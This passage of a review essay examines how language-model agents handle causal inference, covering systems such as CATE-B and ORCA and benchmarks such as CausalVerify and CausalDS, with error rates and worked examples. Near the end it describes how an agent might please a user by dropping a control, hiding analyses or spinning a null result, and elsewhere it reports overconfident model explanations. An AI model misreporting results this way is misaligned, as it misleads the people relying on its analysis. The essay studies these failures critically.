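In Tisane and rTisane, the analyst supplies the causal assumptions. *Causal MAS* (Bazgir, Habibdoust and colleagues, 2025) surveys newer systems in which language models propose the causal graph, choose an estimation method and explain the result. A user of such a system can end up relying on assumptions they never stated.

Berrevoets, Piskorz and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating the Adoption of Causal Inference Methods Through LLM-Empowered Co-Pilot*, try to keep track of how uncertain those assumptions are. Their system, CATE-B, works in three phases:

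1. A causal discovery algorithm looks for patterns of dependence in the data and returns a partial graph. It leaves some links without a direction, because the data fit either one. For each of these, the system retrieves scientific abstracts, and a language model proposes a direction and a confidence score $c$ between 0 and 1.
2. The system lists the sets of variables that would be valid to adjust for if the graph is right, and picks one.
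3. It estimates the effect with a regression or machine-learning method, adjusting for that set.

The new idea is in how CATE-B picks a set in phase 2. The uncertainty of an arrow $e$ is $u(e) = 1 - c(e)$. An arrow is critical for an adjustment set $Z$ if reversing that arrow alone would make $Z$ invalid. The cost of the set is the uncertainty of its most doubtful critical arrow,

$$\text{Cost}(Z) = \max_{e \,\in\, \text{critical}(Z)} u(e),$$

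or 0 if it has no critical arrows. The minimum uncertainty adjustment set is the valid set with the lowest cost.

For example, suppose a school wants to know whether a homework app raises test scores. Richer families are more likely to own a tablet, families with a tablet are more likely to use the app, and family income also affects scores in other ways:

income → tablet → app → score, and income → score

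The non-causal path from app to score runs through tablet and income, so adjusting for either would block it. But the language model assigns only a 60% probability to tablets leading to app use, because some families may have bought a tablet for the app. Suppose it assigns 100% to each of the other arrows.

| Adjust for | Still valid if families bought the tablet for the app? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
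| Tablet | No | 0.4 |
| Tablet and income | No, because the rule excludes anything the treatment affects | 0.4 |
| Income | Yes | 0 |

If families did buy tablets for the app, owning a tablet is a collider of app use and income. Among tablet owners, those who don't use the app would tend to be richer, so adjusting for tablets alone would make the app look worse than it is. Adjusting for income works in both cases, and CATE-B would choose it. An analyst with enough data could test the second story, which implies that income and app use are unrelated, but the rule uses only the graph and the confidence scores.

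The rule is useful when there is a safer set of variables to adjust for, but the licence example has none. If the model draws the arrow from licence to course, the only valid choice is to adjust for licences, however doubtful the arrow. Applying the rule then shows the user that the estimate is fragile but does not make it less so.

A cost of 0 can also be misleading. The rule treats as certain every arrow that the discovery algorithm fixed, and it accounts for reversed arrows but not missing ones. If parents' interest in schoolwork affects both app use and scores but nobody measured it, adjusting for income still has a cost of 0, even though the estimate is biased. Because the cost is a maximum, a set that depends on one arrow with 60% confidence gets the same cost as a set that depends on five such arrows. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 8%.

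Berrevoets and colleagues compare discovery algorithms and estimators, but they do not test this rule against other ways of choosing which variables to adjust for. Their experiments still show how much that choice matters. In one dataset, the true effect of sodium intake on blood pressure is 1.05. Adjusting for age gave positive estimates with all nine estimators, most of them between 0.8 and 1.3. One discovery algorithm led the system to also adjust for protein in the urine, which high blood pressure can cause, and all nine estimates became negative. One estimator went from 0.97 to −0.99, and its result varied by less than 0.01 across ten runs, so a user who saw only the −0.99 would find it very stable.

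CATE-B ends each session with a list of the assumptions it made, which users can go back and change. A user who holds the same false belief as the language model will leave it on the list, so the developers' claim that this step makes sure there are no incorrect assumptions is too strong.

### From a question to a database query

A company's data are usually spread over many tables, so the causal question must also be mapped onto those tables. *ORCA* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that handles every step from the question to the statistical analysis and lets an expert intervene along the way. The system takes the causal graph as an input rather than inferring it.

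A user might ask whether coupons affect how much customers spend. ORCA recommends the relevant tables and writes a database query. If the query fails, a language model reads the error message and tries again, up to three times. If the query runs, the model checks whether the result answers the question. Another module then picks an identification strategy and an estimator from a fixed list. Ordinary causal-inference software computes the effect, and a language model explains it in three to six sentences. The user can give feedback at each step.

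Chung and colleagues tested ORCA on benchmarks and report no user evaluation, so their results do not show whether experts catch its mistakes. For effect estimation, they built a simulated online shop with 18 tables and known effects, and ran everything on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Given the variables and the graph, the model alone gave an estimate within the confidence interval around the true answer for 13% of questions. ORCA did so for 75%, and for 90% when the researchers supplied the correct database query. Much of ORCA's remaining error therefore came from fetching the data, even though the causal graph was right.

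In a sample log in the paper, ORCA tests whether customers who signed up longer ago are less likely to be active. It adjusts for nothing, which is reasonable here because the simulation bases activity on the sign-up date. But the query joins customers to their purchases, and the same customer fills four of the five rows in the data preview. Unless a later step merges these rows, frequent buyers are counted several times and the confidence interval is too narrow. The reported interval runs from −0.00225 to −0.00209 per day, and the explanation describes the finding as robust. It also states that the lack of results from refutation checks, such as replacing the treatment with a random variable, "strengthens our confidence in the finding", but missing results are no evidence either way. The explanation includes a warning that the analysis controlled for no confounders, but it doesn't mention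 the repeated customers.

### What should an agent ask?

rTisane won't produce a model until the analyst has chosen a direction for every link, whereas a language model can always guess and continue. Zhang and Coston's figures are counts of warnings, not of questions to the user. ORCA and CATE-B both let users correct them, but neither paper's experiments measure how often the system asks users to clarify an ambiguous question or how well they answer.

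The wording of the question also matters. If the agent asks "Do you mean that drivers were more likely to enrol?", it is checking whether it has understood the organiser, and an organiser who is wrong about the course will say yes. Asking "When did people get their licences?" tests the assumption itself. Some users won't know, like the researcher who wasn't comfortable calling anything a cause, and pressing them would only produce a guess. If the user doesn't know, the agent can report both 0 and 24 and explain that the choice between them depends on the licence dates.

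## How often does code that runs return the wrong estimate?

Suppose the organiser has found the licence dates, so the agent knows which effect to estimate. It still has to pick a method and write code that computes the right number. Most researchers test this stage on simulated data, where they know the right number.

In CausalVerify, a benchmark from September 2026, Zhang and colleagues score an analysis at four layers:

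1. Method recognition: whether the model picks the right type of design, such as an instrumental variable.
2. Design specification: whether its estimand, variables, comparison group and assumptions match those of a reference design.
3. Execution: whether the code runs.
4. Recovery: whether the estimate is close to a reference estimate computed from the same data.

An agent can pass the method recognition and execution layers but fail recovery. In the support-call experiment, for example, it might correctly use the random offer as its instrument and write code that runs, but report the 4-point effect of the offer as the effect of the call.

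### One attempt at each of 100 datasets

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 datasets: 30 for difference-in-differences, 24 for instrumental variables, 22 for regression discontinuity and 24 for event studies, which measure how an outcome such as a share price changes around a dated event. Seven models received a research question, a description of the data and a preview of the file, and wrote R code in a single reply. They could not run or correct the code, so they were not working as agents. Another language model then looked for the estimated effect in the output. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 50% of the reference value.

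Of the 700 replies, 274 had no code or code that crashed, which are failures a user can see. The code in the other 426 ran, but 66 of those (15.5%) still failed. Of these, 40 gave a wrong estimate and 26 gave none that the second model could find. Only the 40 wrong estimates are clearly silent errors, because a user who gets no estimate will probably notice, unless they mistake another number in the output for the effect.

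A 50% tolerance is generous. If the reference is −10, any estimate from −5 to −15 is close enough, so even the misleading raw comparison of customers with and without a call, −15, would be on the borderline. At a 10% tolerance, the failure share rises to 27.2%. But 34 of the 40 wrong estimates fail even at a 100% tolerance, which means they were more than twice the size of the reference or had the opposite sign.

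The models differed widely:

| Model | Ran | Correct | Wrong estimate | No estimate found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 88 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 72 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 62 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| o3 | 50 | 46 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi | 45 | 10 | 21 | 14 |

Kimi accounts for 35 of the 66 failures. Without it, the failure share is 8.1%, and 5% of the code that ran gave a wrong estimate. Gemini's perfect record is misleading, because 55 of its replies hit a cap on output length and most of those contained no code. Zhang and colleagues later ran three open-weight models, whose failure shares ranged from 1 in 35 (Qwen3) to 21 in 41 (Llama 3.3).

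Some failures had a recognisable cause. In five, the code reported the wrong stage of an instrumental-variable analysis. In 11, mostly event studies, the time window or scale didn't match the reference. Regression discontinuity had the highest failure rate, at 16 of 70 (23%), compared with about 14% for each of the other designs.

Wrong estimates were hard to detect from the models' written answers or confidence ratings. A simple keyword search for the direction of the effect found the true direction in 68% of the replies with correct estimates and 60% of the other replies whose code ran. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in their output, six of the seven gave similar ratings whether the output was right or wrong.

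### Two models, one wrong number

Getting the same answer from a second model is not strong evidence that the answer is correct. In an early version of the benchmark, nine models analysed the same regression-discontinuity dataset, and all produced code that ran. The reference estimate was 1.428, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek, which come from different companies, both returned 5.075.

Two models made the same mistake of restricting the data before calling rdrobust, a standard package for regression discontinuity designs. Restricting the data left only about 21 effective observations. The two models' estimates agreed to three decimal places, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

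Coding agents may also repeat their own mistakes. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined programming tasks for which an agent submitted a wrong fix on all five attempts. The five fixes resembled one another much more than fixes for different tasks did. This is weak evidence, since any two fixes for the same code will share some text, but it is consistent with the regression-discontinuity case.

### Packages and hand-written methods

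Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the scenarios in Python with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and o3. Of the 58 Python analyses that ran, 14 failed, compared with 1 of 60 in R for the same models and tasks. The researchers don't explain the gap, but one possible reason is that R has ready-made packages for statistical methods that models more often program themselves in Python.

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that code can run and still return badly wrong estimates. The study reused a 2016 competition in which statisticians wrote a single script to estimate a treatment effect in each of 7,700 simulated datasets. ChatGPT Codex 5.2 received the same instructions and wrote 20 scripts, each in one attempt. Three did not run. Of the 17 that ran, five had typical errors of between 3 and 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome.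 An effect of 0.8 standard deviations is already considered large.

All five were among the nine working scripts in which the model programmed a weighting method from scratch. The other eight scripts used an existing package for causal forests, a machine-learning method, and none of them failed this badly. Their estimates were about as accurate as those of mid-ranking human entries. This suggests that a user should prefer an agent that calls a tested package, although the two groups of scripts also used different methods.

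Users would soon notice the largest of these errors, because nobody would believe an effect of a billion standard deviations. The error measure averages squared errors over all 7,700 datasets, so a few absurd estimates could make a script's average error huge even if its other estimates were sensible. Perrett and colleagues found that the human entries varied much less, but the statisticians could presumably test their scripts before submitting them, whereas the model could not.

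### How much depends on the scoring?

Zhang and colleagues changed their scoring three times after collecting most of the outputs. These changes lowered the share of running code scored as a failure from 56.1% to 33.1% and then to 15.5%, though the models' code stayed the same.

The changes were reasonable, but they were made after the results were known, and each one lowered the failure rate. The original scorer compared estimates with the effect built into the simulation, which even a perfect analysis will miss by chance in a limited sample. The later scorer compared them with a reference estimate, which differs from the built-in effect by at least 10% in 58 of the 100 datasets. It also used a language model instead of fixed text patterns to find the estimate, and accepted some event-study results reported over a different time window. In the 42 datasets where the built-in effect and the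 reference estimate differ by less than 10%, the final failure share is 14.9%, so the change of reference, at least, does not seem to hide many errors.

A human annotator checked 50 outputs, most of them difficult cases. The annotator found an effect to compare in 44 and agreed with the automatic verdict on 39 of those. All five disagreements were on event studies. In 15 of the 50 outputs, the annotator found more than one number that could plausibly be the answer, and an ordinary user would face the same difficulty.

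The benchmark also leaves out many of the errors that are hardest to spot. Its reference for difference-in-differences is a two-way fixed effects regression, so it doesn't test whether a model detects the negative weights that can arise when regions start treatment at different times. For instrumental variables, it tests the calculation but not the exclusion restriction.

### What if the model gets the right design?

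In the other main part of the study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a better design leads to a better estimate. For each of 23 published papers, they built a simulated "twin" dataset with the same structure but a newly chosen effect. Nine models each read a description of each paper's question, data and setting, and committed to a design before seeing any data.

In a separate call, each model received its own design and the column names of the twin, and wrote Python code for the analysis. In a third call, each model wrote the code again, this time from the reference design and conventions such as the units and the type of standard error. The researchers ran every script on 20 versions of the twin.

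The scoring was stricter than in the first test. The estimate had to be within half a standard error of the reference estimate, and its standard error had to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference standard error. In the job-training example, where the unadjusted difference is 24 points with a standard error of about 6.7, an estimate between about 21 and 27 would be close enough.

| Outcome, as a share of all runs | Model's own design | Reference design |
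|---|---|---|
| Ran, with estimate and standard error both right | 15.0% | 51.5% |
| Ran, with at least one of them wrong | about 27% | about 4% |
| Did not run | about 58% | about 45% |

The lower two rows are approximate, because they combine execution rates that Zhang and colleagues report separately.

They rightly conclude that a good design is not enough, since 48.5% of runs still failed with the reference design, but nearly all of those failures were code that didn't run. The reference design removed most of the silent errors. Among completed runs, almost two-thirds were wrong when the models used their own designs, compared with about 7% when they used the reference design. In the 66 cases where a model's code ran under both designs, the share of correct results rose from 35.9% to 98.5% with the reference design.

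Many of the loud failures came from the rules of the test. Scripts could use only Python's standard library and three data-handling packages, none of them made for causal inference, so the models had to program most estimators themselves. They had one attempt and a limit on output length, which 35 of the 608 calls hit. None of GPT-4o's scripts for its own designs ran, because they all broke the rules in the same way. If an agent had normal software and could read error messages, its scripts would presumably crash less often.

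Some of the "wrong" results in the middle row are not errors, because a defensible design that differs from the reference can easily move an estimate by half a standard error. The models also had to guess some conventions when they used their own designs. In a pilot test, one model measured an effect per $1,000 where the reference used another unit, and its estimates came out about 1,055 times too large. Zhang and colleagues blamed their own instructions and excluded the case. When only the estimate has to be correct, the share of correct runs still rises from 21.1% to 53.6%, so the gain doesn't depend on conventions for standard errors.

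The quality of the models' own designs is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues say that 140 of 187 designs (75%) had no critical mismatch with the reference, but only 23 met that standard in the first blind verdicts. The rest of the 140 passed after the researchers stopped scoring the choice of standard errors and reviewers discarded mismatches on points that the description had left open. Sawarni and colleagues test the separate parts of a design on 139 real datasets.

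*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found a similar gain without simulated data. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, tried to reproduce published results. Given only the methods section, they matched the sign and statistical significance of the published effect in 69% and 78% of cases. Given the regression specification as well, they did so in 93% and 98%. The gain shows that many of the mismatches came from details the methods section left out, though matching a published result doesn't show that the estimate is correct.

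### Claude models and references built by Claude

Agents based on Claude models drafted the reference designs, built the twin datasets and judged the models' designs, under the researchers' rules. Two of the nine models tested were also Claude models, and they got the best results with the reference designs. They may have been better at programming, or they may have had similar tendencies to the agents that drafted those designs. Excluding these two models, supplying the reference design still raises the share of correct runs from 9.3% to 39.4%.

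Zhang and colleagues then built six more paper-and-twin pairs to test whether the result held. Supplying the reference design raised the share of correct runs from 6.1% to 24.1%. For four of these pairs, the researchers added missing conventions after seeing the first results and repeated the test. This raised the share of correct runs with the reference design from 22.2% to 39.8%. They settled every convention beforehand only for the last two pairs.

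On those two pairs, the share of correct runs rose from 1.1% to 28.6% with the reference design. The whole gain came from the Claude models, which were correct in every run with that design, while the other models went from 0.5% to 0%. Most of the other models' scripts did not run, which shared habits would not easily explain. Only o3 and DeepSeek, on one pair each, produced code that ran with the reference design but returned the wrong estimate. Two pairs are too few to rule out either explanation.

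### Can a second attempt fix it?

An agent can usually try again, so two further experiments gave the models a second attempt. In the first, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5, o3 and Kimi that an earlier analysis had failed and let them revise it once, without showing the error message or the right answer. The models fixed 33 of 100 analyses that had not run and 8 of 36 that had run but failed. Of the 41 repairs, 32 kept the same type of statistical method, which suggests the models were mostly fixing broken code.

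The difference between crashes and silent errors was clearer in the second experiment, which used the 23 pairs. The model saw the error message if a script had crashed, but learned only how many runs were wrong if the script had run and missed the reference. Among scripts that had crashed, 22.9% gave at least one correct result after revision, compared with 7.1% of those that had run without any correct result. In some cases, the models got a correct result by changing the plan. Of 20 scripts that went from no correct results to at least one, seven came with a statement that they departed from the original design.

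Outside an experiment, nobody tells an agent that its estimate is wrong, so retrying should reduce loud failures much more than silent ones.

Some code that crashes could return a wrong estimate once it is repaired, but an accident in the study suggests that this is not inevitable. Zhang and colleagues first ran the code from Qwen3 and DeepSeek without several common R packages. After they installed the packages, 31 more analyses ran, and 30 of those were correct.

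### Results from newer models

The main tests used models available between March and August 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, and stronger models have since appeared. A pilot with GPT-5.6 Sol covered six of the 23 papers, including the one with the unclear units. On three of the other five papers, GPT-5.6 Sol got every completed run right with its own design.

In a fourth case, an event study, GPT-5.6 Sol planned to use share prices from 250 to 31 days before the event, but the dataset covered only 60 trading days per firm. Its code checked for this and stopped with an error, which is safer than silently using a shorter period.

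The remaining paper was a study of the mita, a system of forced labour in colonial Peru. The model's design differed from the reference in several ways, including the variable that defines the cutoff. The code ran on all 20 datasets but returned a wrong estimate on every one, with signs that varied between datasets. The standard errors were 16 to 28 times those of the reference, so a careful reader would at least have seen that the estimates were very imprecise.

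*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, as agents that could run code, read the results and try again. Each task combines a story with a simulated causal system, so the researchers know the correct answer. Depending on the task, the agent has to estimate an effect, give a confidence interval, make a prediction or make a judgement about the causal graph. Many of the datasets contain noisy measurements of variables instead of their true values.

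Over three runs of 300 tasks, the agents failed 28.9% of the time, but only 4.8% of those failures were crashes or missing answers. These affected about 1.4% of all tasks, compared with 39% of the single-reply R analyses in CausalVerify. The tasks differ too much to compare error rates directly, but agents that can retry clearly fail mostly by returning wrong answers that look normal. GPT-6 Astra had the fewest failures, about 55 of 300 tasks per run, and none was a crash.

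In 60% of the wrong numerical answers, the estimate was within 25% of the true value but the 95% confidence interval excluded it, which is less serious than a badly wrong effect. Even a perfect method's intervals would exclude the true value one time in 20, so some of these cases aren't mistakes. But it happened too often, usually because the intervals were too narrow, and a user would have thought the estimates were more precise than they were.

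Agents also failed by answering questions that the data could not settle. For example, an agent that gave −10 as the average effect of support calls on all customers would be assuming that calls work equally well on customers who declined them. On the tasks modelled on real research, GPT-6 Astra wrongly answered such questions 4% of the time, while GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, did so 54% of the time. Leban and colleagues found that most of these errors involved an instrument. Some analysts would accept the extra assumption, but the user needs to know that the answer depends on it.

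Repeating the analysis would not reliably reveal wrong estimates. When an agent gave a wrong numerical answer on a task at least once, it did so in all three runs 52% of the time. When it crashed or gave no usable answer at least once, it did so in all three runs only 8% of the time.

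## Which parts of a research design do language models get wrong?

Most of the silent errors in Zhang and colleagues' experiment disappeared when the models received a reference design instead of using their own. The models' designs could have failed because, for instance, the models chose the wrong estimand, left out a confounder or used the wrong column as the treatment.

CausalReasoningBenchmark, the test by Sawarni and colleagues, checks each part of a design and scores the estimate separately. It has 174 questions about 139 real datasets, with 120 drawn from 73 political science papers and 54 from three textbooks. The model gets a written question, a data file and a description of the columns. It fills in a form with the strategy (the type of design), the estimand, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables and any details the strategy needs, such as the cutoff in a regression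 discontinuity. It also writes a script to estimate the effect.

GPT-5.3 chose the same strategy as the reference design in 141 cases (81.0%) but got the whole form right in only 66 (37.9%). It left out required controls in 42 cases, included harmful ones in 10, and named the wrong treatment variable in 22.

### The parts of a design

Sawarni and colleagues also tested an older model, GPT-5, on 173 questions and reported how often each part of the form was wrong. The examples below use the support calls and the training course.

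| Part of the design | Example of an error | GPT-5's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Giving the effect on customers who take a call as the effect on all customers | 67 |
| Required controls | Ignoring licences that people held before the course | 36 |
| Treatment | Using the offer of a call as if it were the call | 34 |
| Strategy | Comparing customers with and without a call when the company randomised the offer | 27 |
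| Details of the strategy | Naming the wrong instrument, cutoff or time variable | 21 |
| Harmful controls | Adjusting for licences that people earned on the course | 17 |
| Outcome | Measuring satisfaction instead of churn | 8 |

Many designs had more than one error, so the counts add up to more than the 121 designs that failed. Both models left out required controls more often than they added harmful ones. The scoring doesn't penalize harmless extra controls, so the models gained nothing by keeping their lists of controls short.

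GPT-5's results by type of design were:

| Design | Whole design right | Right strategy | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression discontinuity | 17 of 44 (38.6%) | 41 of 44 (93.2%) | 12.1% |
| Covariate adjustment | 11 of 39 (28.2%) | 30 of 39 (76.9%) | 14.3% |
| Instrumental variable | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 19 of 22 (86.4%) | 21.5% |
| Difference-in-differences | 17 of 67 (25.4%) | 55 of 67 (82.1%) | 18.2% |

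The model also got the only randomised experiment right. Regression discontinuity was the easiest of the four larger groups, perhaps because it has one cutoff and one variable that decides who falls on which side. Sawarni and colleagues point out that the gap between how often the model named the strategy correctly and how often it got the whole design right was largest for instrumental variables, though only slightly. It was 59 percentage points, compared with 57 for difference-in-differences and 55 for regression discontinuity. With only 22 questions on instruments, a single answer moves the result by almost 5 points.

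### Two instruments

One question comes from a study by Coppock and Green on whether voting is habit-forming. Before local elections in November 2007, a campaign mailed randomly chosen households encouragement to vote. The question is how voting in November affected voting in a primary the following January.

People who vote in one election tend to vote in the next, so comparing November's voters with its non-voters would exaggerate the effect of voting in November on voting in January. The reference design treats voting in November as the treatment and the mailing as an instrument, and it estimates the effect on people whose November turnout the mailing changed. The column that records the mailing is called "treatmen", so an agent that relies on that name would estimate the effect of the mailing on January turnout instead.

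The question specifies the effect in the group whose November turnout the experiment changed, which almost reveals the instrument and the estimand. An ordinary user would more likely ask whether voting is habit-forming and leave the agent to work out the rest. The reference design also assumes that the mailing affected January turnout only by getting people to vote in November. If remembering the mailing's message also affected whether some recipients voted in January, a model could match the reference exactly and still get the wrong answer.

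GPT-5.3 missed the instrument in another question, on whether growing up with sisters affects men's political attitudes. Some parents keep having children until they have a boy or a girl, so men with many sisters may come from different kinds of families than men with few. Healy and Malhotra, whose study the question uses, avoided this problem by using the sex of a younger sibling as the instrument, because it is a matter of chance. In a data file, it looks like another background variable. An agent that adjusted for it as a control would remove the random part of the variation in the number of sisters and keep the part that depends on the parents.

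### Do the errors change the estimate?

Although 108 designs had at least one error, 83.3% of GPT-5.3's estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval around the reference estimate. At least 79 of the flawed designs must have produced an estimate inside that interval. Only two estimates (1.15%) were statistically significant in the opposite direction to a significant reference estimate.

This is partly because the intervals can be wide. In the training example, the interval ran from about 11 to 37 points, so an estimate of 12 would count as a match for 24. Zhang and colleagues counted estimates as matching if they differed by up to half a standard error, whereas the limit here is almost two, which helps explain why a wrong design seemed to matter more in their test. About 82% of GPT-5's estimates also fell inside the reference interval, but in 22% of cases its result differed from the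 reference on whether the effect was statistically significant, which might lead a user to act differently.

A flawed design can also give a good estimate by luck. Leaving out a confounder does little harm in a dataset where it is weak, but could reverse the result in another.

Some errors would not change the estimate. In 28 cases, GPT-5.3's name for the effect that a regression discontinuity measures differed from the name in the reference. This effect is an average for units at the cutoff. Some researchers call it a local average treatment effect, while others reserve that term for the effect on compliers. The code would be the same under either name, but a user could be misled if the agent presented the result as the average effect on everyone.

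### A randomised trial that no longer is one

Another 24 errors come from a teaching dataset about the Infant Health and Development Program, which offered specialist care to premature babies with low birth weight. GPT-5.3 treated the data as a randomised experiment, but the reference design adjusts for covariates.

The model was right about where the data came from. R Documentation's *Infant Health and Development Program Data* describes a randomised experiment that ran from 1985 to 1988 and measured infants' cognitive test scores. But in 2011, the statistician Jennifer Hill adapted the data to imitate a study without randomisation. Curth, Svensson and colleagues explain in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* that she removed the treated children whose mothers were not white. This made the two groups no longer comparable, and left 139 treated and 608 untreated children. She also replaced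 the real outcomes with simulated ones so that researchers would know the true effect.

The word "randomised" therefore describes the original trial but not the data in the file. An agent could have found the problem by comparing the two groups' background variables, which differ more than they should after randomisation. But the mistake is understandable, because R Documentation calls the study randomised and labels all 25 background variables "confounders" without explaining why a randomised experiment would have any.

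GPT-5 chose the wrong strategy in only 9 of the 39 questions on covariate adjustment, so it can't have made GPT-5.3's mistake 24 times. That doesn't necessarily make GPT-5 the better model. GPT-5.3 may have had fewer clues, because Sawarni and colleagues checked their descriptions for hints that would reveal the answers. GPT-5.3's 24 errors also make up most of its 33 wrong strategies, and they are closer to one repeated mistake than to 24 separate ones.

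If the disputed label and this dataset were not counted against GPT-5.3, up to 68% of its designs could be correct. The other 56 would still each contain at least one mistake.

Some of those may be reasonable alternatives, because the benchmark has only one reference design per question. A similar problem lowered the first design scores in Zhang and colleagues' test. The reference designs can also be too simple. Sawarni and colleagues describe the choice of estimator as largely technical once the design is settled, and mention two-way fixed effects for difference-in-differences. But in the two-region example, that regression gave an estimate with the wrong sign.

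### What happens without hints?

Users rarely name the confounder in their question. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much hints like this help language models. Its benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 75 simulated datasets that cover 15 challenges in six areas: confounding and selection, experiments, counterfactuals, mediators, the direction of causation, and whether a result applies elsewhere.

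Each challenge comes in five wordings. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest wording names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome. Ten models answered in two ways, either directly from the raw data or by writing code and interpreting its output. GPT-4o scored the answers against a rubric. Three statistics students also graded 150 answers, and their scores differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the available points.

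| Model | Direct answer | With code | With code, easiest wording | With code, hardest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7% | 43.0% | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 37.3% | 57.8% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4% | 36.1% | 55.6% | 16.5% |
| Mistral-7b | 14.4% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 2.7% |

Code helped most, on average, with judging whether a result applies elsewhere. It also helped the stronger models with confounding, where GPT-4.1's score rose from 17% to 47%. It helped less with working out which variable causes which, where no model scored above 27% with code and o4-mini scored 37% without it. The smallest models often wrote code that failed, which explains why Mistral's score fell.

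These percentages are shares of rubric points, not of correct answers. For some challenges, the rubric includes points for details such as confidence intervals and limitations, and the easiest wordings are more likely to include a request for them. Part of the drop in scores between the easiest and hardest wordings may therefore come from missing details rather than worse causal reasoning.

Du and colleagues also tested whether a name could override the data. They simulated a drink that was beneficial in one dataset and harmful in another, and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful in both datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial under both names in both datasets. None of the three models changed its answer with the data, so each was right half the time. The columns in a company's data have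 suggestive names too, so an agent may not look hard for a confounder when a loyalty programme appears to increase loyalty.

These are old models. In Leban and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, including tasks where the right answer is that the data can't identify the effect. Most of the other models passed about 67–81%. In one task, the agent has to name the variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating how irrigation affects soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both but wasn't measured, so the agent has to notice that no set of controls is enough. The task description states that permeability affects both, which a real user might not know or think to mention.

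### Designing a study from a description

An agent may also have to suggest a design before anyone has collected data. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 744 published studies of policies such as tax reforms. It gave models the background of each policy, but not the study's design, and asked them to propose a method, variables, comparison groups and assumptions. The main test used 74 studies from 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

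GPT-5.1 got the highest overall score of the models working alone, 0.578 out of 1, but scored only 49.3% on choosing the method. Common errors included confusing difference-in-differences with instrumental variables and overlooking matching.

Of the 74 studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, so a program that always chose it would have matched the published method 57% of the time. None of the models working alone did that well. But this result is hard to interpret and may overstate the models' errors. Researchers often choose a method because of the data they can get, and a short description of a tax reform may not reveal whether there is a usable instrument or a comparison region. A model that proposes a different method could still have a sound design.

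Shi and colleagues also built a system in which several agents propose, simulate and criticise a design. With GPT-5.1, it raised the score for naming the outcome from 0.66 to 0.97, but the score for choosing the method rose only from 0.49 to 0.52. If the description doesn't determine the method, agents can't work it out by discussing it more.

### Choosing which experiment to run

When the data can't settle a question, an agent may be able to run an experiment. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output has dropped. The agent can change about 25 settings and run up to 15 experiments to find a fix that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. The agent must also explain the cause. The researchers assigned each setting's causal role at random, so the agent can't rely on what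 it knows about greenhouses.

GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 53% of cases, and in 43% it also explained the cause correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 did both in 17% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models each did both in less than 4%. A short script that ranks the settings by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them found a fix in about 51% of cases, nearly as many as GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, though the script had some advantages, such as keeping all its data in memory.

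Agents did much better when the question specified what to compare. In another part of the benchmark, they answered questions such as whether one named variable affects another, and could request data or experiments first. Nine of 17 models got at least 96% of these right in at least one agent setup. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of them, although it almost never repaired a production system.

In Chen and colleagues' repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 tested a relevant setting on its own in 59% of cases, and in the helpful direction in only 44%. In some systems, confounding had reversed the correlation in the existing data, so an agent that relied on it would change the setting in the harmful direction. The two GPT-6 models tested the right setting in the right direction in almost 90% of cases but ran a working fix in only about half. They most often missed a second setting or the right dose.

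No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes, or more than 6% of those in which a treatment helped one group and harmed another. In the second kind, the agent had to recommend a different treatment for each group and also fix a second problem. An agent that looks only at the average effect can miss such differences between groups.

Agents recommended 95% of the working fixes they had run, but correctly explained the cause for only 55% of them. A user could apply such a fix to the same system without trouble, but could go wrong by relying on the explanation to repair a different system.

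Poor record-keeping caused some of the failures. At each step, the agent saw only its latest result and its own notes, though it could still run code on the earlier data. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history, the share of cases with both a working fix and a correct explanation rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, but GPT-6.1 Sol didn't improve.

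## Does the result a user hopes for change what the agent reports?

Most benchmarks ask neutral questions, but users often hope for a particular answer. The organiser of the job-training course may need funding for another year and tell the agent, "Show that the course works." Suppose people got their licences before the course, so the right estimate is 0. The agent could leave licences out of the regression and get an estimate of 24 points. It could run the regression with and without licences and report only the 24-point estimate. Or it could report the estimate of 0 but describe the results as encouraging.

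Any of these would please the organiser, but a reviewer would have to check a different place to notice each one: the code, the full list of analyses, or the text of the report. People call all three sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to want. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that the term has no consistent definition and covers anything from agreeing with a false claim to praising the user too much. Experiments that keep the data fixed and vary only the request show more precisely what the request changes.

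### Asking for a significant result

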